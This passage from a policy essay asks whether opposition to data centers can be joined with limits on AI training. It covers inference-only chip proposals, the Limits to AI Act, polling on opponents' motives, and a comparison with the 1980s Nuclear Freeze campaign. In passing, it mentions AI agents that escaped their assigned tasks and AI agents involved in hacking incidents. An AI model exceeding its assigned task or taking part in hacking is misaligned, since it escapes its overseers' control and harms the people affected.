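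Krueger thinks a moratorium on data centers would not be enough. He and 26 researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips could run approved models but could not train new ones, even if the chips were stolen or smuggled. Governments would also have to find and control the training chips already in use, and the researchers estimate that more than 99.9% of those could be located.

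Even a tiny remainder of chips could matter under a strict limit. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100 chips, 0.1% would be 20,000. Together in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about two weeks, and a run at the 10^24 ceiling in MIRI's draft agreement in a day and a half. A run at Aguirre's ceiling would take them nearly four years. The chips would be hard to hide because they would need about 28 megawatts of power.

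Krueger's proposal would do little for most people who attend zoning hearings, because a data center full of inference-only chips could use as much electricity and water, and make as much noise, as one full of training chips. The proposal addresses the fear of AI that he attributes to voters, but someone who opposes a data center because they worry about a nearby well would have no particular reason to support it.

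### Ways to join the two causes

The Limits to AI Act, proposed by the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), is meant to serve both groups. CASSE wants countries to stop pursuing economic growth. Kirsten Stade introduces the act in Resilience's *Beyond a moratorium* (2026), starting with AI agents that escaped their assigned tasks and the risk of human extinction. She then turns to rising energy and water use and the resulting air and noise pollution, harms she says are already happening. She presents the act as a limit on the threats to both "humanity and the natural world".

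Stade connects the two through growth. She argues that business and political leaders are so intent on record growth that they barely consider human welfare. Her figures on data center size can also support both arguments. The largest data center of 2010 could draw 0.1 gigawatts, and Nvidia has announced plans for one a hundred times larger. A 10-gigawatt site would need an enormous amount of electricity, which matters to ratepayers. It could also finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four days, by the earlier arithmetic for H100 chips.

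But the act also ties AI safety to a position that most politicians in both parties reject. A legislator who fears losing control of AI would have to explain why the remedy comes from a group that opposes economic growth, and supporters of energy abundance would likely oppose the act. The freeze's critics warned about a similar association in March.

Sanders has kept the aims in separate bills, one on data center construction and, six months later, one on superintelligence. That order is consistent with the hope that a simple demand makes later limits easier to imagine. It doesn't prove that the first bill led to the second, because AI agents were involved in several hacking incidents between the two bills, and AI companies' own leaders called for a slowdown during that time.

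At the local level, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, tells campaigners in *AI Regulation* that AI rules go "hand in hand" with data center rules. It does not want data centers to serve technology that harms people, such as surveillance tools. But a town could adopt rules on facial recognition without affecting the size of any training run.

Permits could link opposition to data centers with limits on training more directly. A state could require any company that asks for a very large grid connection to disclose how many AI chips it will install and whether it will train models with them. Local residents would learn more about the project, and a future regulator would have part of the information needed to enforce a cap. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), depends on tracking chips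 and checking how companies use them, so a training limit would also require knowledge of physical sites. Legislators could easily add training to the Moratorium Act's eleven reporting items.

### Do data centers stand in for AI?

Andy Masley, a blogger who fears advanced AI but thinks many complaints about data centers are mistaken, doubts that the opposition is secretly about AI. Masley notes that when Gallup asked people who opposed data centers in their area to explain why in their own words, only 14% to 27% mentioned AI, depending on how much two of Gallup's categories overlap. In a July Fox News poll that asked for one primary reason, most answers were also about the effects of the buildings.

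Masley also finds little sign that people oppose data centers to punish technology companies. In one poll, only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon, and Amazon's warehouses are popular. He attributes the opposition to years of news stories about water and power, which people had little reason to question, and admits that this explanation is convenient for him.

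The essay *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* argues that people often don't know why they oppose something. It says data centers combine several things Americans already distrust, including AI, large technology companies, big money and new construction, and that people look for specific reasons afterward. It also cites a 1965 proposal for a National Data Center to hold government records, which the privacy scholar Arthur Miller called a "lightning rod" for vague discontent about computers. Computers themselves had never faced comparable anger.

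Statistical evidence is mixed on whether opposition to data centers reflects views of AI. Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026) reports that in Milltown's survey, views of data centers were closely tied to views of AI, and only 8% of opponents knew of a data center near their home. The University of Virginia's experiment also tied views of data centers to views of the AI industry, and it is better evidence on this point than the popularity of Amazon's warehouses. But in Annenberg's surveys, local opposition rose while expectations about AI hardly changed. Annenberg also found opposition among both frequent AI users and people who never use AI.

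Stable opinions of AI don't rule out the stand-in theory. A person may have distrusted AI for years but had no way to act on it until a developer applied to build nearby. But if that were the whole explanation, frequent AI users should be much more welcoming of data centers, and more opponents should mention AI when asked. Masley is probably right about what most opponents consciously object to, while distrust of AI makes many of them more willing to believe the worst about a project.

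### Would the same people support both?

Data center opponents who don't mention AI might still support a limit on it. In Annenberg's survey, 61% opposed a local data center and 68% said that "too little" had been done to regulate AI, according to WHYY. At least 29% of respondents must therefore have held both views, which is nearly half of the opponents. The true overlap is probably higher, but wanting more regulation is very different from wanting a cap.

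The AI Policy Institute's June survey comes closer. It found that 57% would rather have no local data center than one without AI rules, and 63% would rather ban more powerful AI for now than leave it unregulated. At least 20% of voters must have chosen both, which is about a third of those who rejected the data center. It may also be that everyone who rejected the data center chose the ban. Because the same 1,007 people answered both questions, a table of one answer against the other would show the actual overlap.

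Some opponents of data centers would not support limits on training. In Oregon, 40% of voters with a positive impression of AI wanted to halt new data centers, and they have no obvious reason to want those limits.

No published study appears to have asked local campaigners whether they also support limits on AI. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), which studied discussions on Reddit, reports that research on public opinion about data centers "remains limited". News reports describe a few individual cases. At an August rally outside a senator's office in Philadelphia, Sharmin Hossain told WHYY that she and her friends were "scared of AI", and also mentioned climate change, water, electricity prices and surveillance. Maria Serna talked about her electric bill and surveillance cameras. Neither lived near a proposed data center, and both had complaints about technology that went beyond data center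 construction. However, people who travel to such a rally are not typical even of activists.

Organizations already combine the two issues in their appeals. Food & Water Watch's *The People Have Spoken*, for example, condemns the harm data centers do to communities and the harm "unregulated AI" does to society. Food & Water Watch is an environmental group, so its members may have joined because of the first issue and care less about the second.

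There also seems to be no experiment on whether linking the causes gains or loses support. In Change Research's poll, mentioning AI in a description of data centers made almost no difference to opposition, which suggests that campaigners wouldn't lose many people by bringing it up. However, the AI Policy Institute's results suggest that about a third of the people who would keep out an unregulated data center could accept AI guardrails instead of a construction freeze. A campaign for both might therefore end with AI rules and more data centers. Someone who wanted a limit on training might accept that outcome, but it wouldn't satisfy neighbors who object to the noise.

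### The Nuclear Freeze campaign

The campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s turned a technical subject into a mass cause with one simple demand, proposed by a young defense researcher named Randall Forsberg: the United States and the Soviet Union should both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Supporters didn't need to understand missile accuracy or warhead yields. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, peace groups were already asking for an American moratorium when Forsberg told them in 1979 that the great majority of Americans would agree if it applied to both countries.

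Organizers of the nuclear freeze campaign began with local ballots. In November 1980, 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for the freeze. One Massachusetts organizer said in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level* that the ballot question gave organizers "a marvelous tool for educating people", through house meetings, rallies and television spots. By the fall of 1982, the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and in all but three of the localities.

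About 10.7 million of 18 million voters, or roughly 60%, supported the nuclear freeze, according to NukeWatch. That was a clear win, but support was well below the level in polls, where 72% were in favor and 20% opposed, or 78% support among people who took a side. The places that voted were not a representative sample of the country, and the Reagan administration had campaigned against the measures. Reagan said in California that a freeze would leave the country open to "nuclear blackmail", and the measure there passed with only about 52%. Data center restrictions have done as well on ballots as in polls, but no president has yet campaigned against them across whole states.

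Congress was harder to win over. The House narrowly rejected an immediate freeze in 1982, according to Macmillan's history textbook *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*. In May 1983 it passed a weaker, nonbinding resolution by 278 to 149, but the Republican Senate blocked a similar one that October. Reagan won 49 states in 1984 against a Democrat whose platform included the freeze, and the freeze campaign soon faded.

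Writers disagree about what the freeze movement achieved. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited it with Congress's refusal in December 1982 to pay for immediate production of the MX missile. But many House members evidently saw the freeze resolution as an easy way to satisfy voters, since the House voted to release money for the MX about three weeks after passing it.

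Wittner goes much further, arguing that the campaign pushed Reagan toward arms control. In April 1982, shortly after senators proposed a freeze, Reagan began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war. In the fall of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Western peace activists influenced the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who later signed major treaties with Reagan and George H. W. Bush. Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) likewise credits the campaign with creating the conditions for negotiations.

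Other accounts give the freeze campaign less credit. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* describes a movement that peaked with the huge New York rally of June 1982 and then steadily declined. The historian Paul Lettow argued in a 2005 book that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons long before the campaign began. The timing is also consistent with other causes. Talks on medium-range missiles in Europe began in November 1981, before the freeze reached Congress, and European protests were then the administration's greater concern, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. The most important treaties came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. Public pressure probably made Reagan talk differently and sooner, but it is much harder to show that the treaties depended on it.

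In March 1983, Reagan also responded to the public's fear by proposing a defense against missiles, promising safety without a halt to weapons production. AI companies can make a similar offer with safety tests and guardrails, and the forced-choice polls suggest that many voters would accept it.

### Where the comparison fails

Supporters of the nuclear freeze were voting on the weapons they feared. A campaign that moves from data centers to training has to persuade people who joined for one reason to support it for a different one. The nuclear case is therefore more encouraging for a campaign directly about AI than for one that starts with data centers, because millions of people voted on a danger that didn't affect their electric bills or the view from their homes.

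Forsberg's demand also applied to both superpowers from the start, which made it easier to answer the charge of unilateral disarmament. A town's construction freeze binds only that town, and even the national Moratorium Act would begin with the United States alone. Krueger's pause and MIRI's agreement are closer to Forsberg's design, but the United States and China have no AI treaty comparable to the limits on nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union had already negotiated in the 1970s.

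Governments were the only customers for nuclear weapons, so stopping production would not have taken a useful product away from anyone. More than a billion people use AI, and companies have invested heavily in selling it to them. Satellites could also count missile silos, but a training run looks much like any other computing work from outside the data center.

The local votes also differed in legal effect. The 1982 nuclear freeze measures were advisory, so they mainly put pressure on Washington. Many of the 2026 data center measures halt construction, which gives residents a reason to stop campaigning once they have won.
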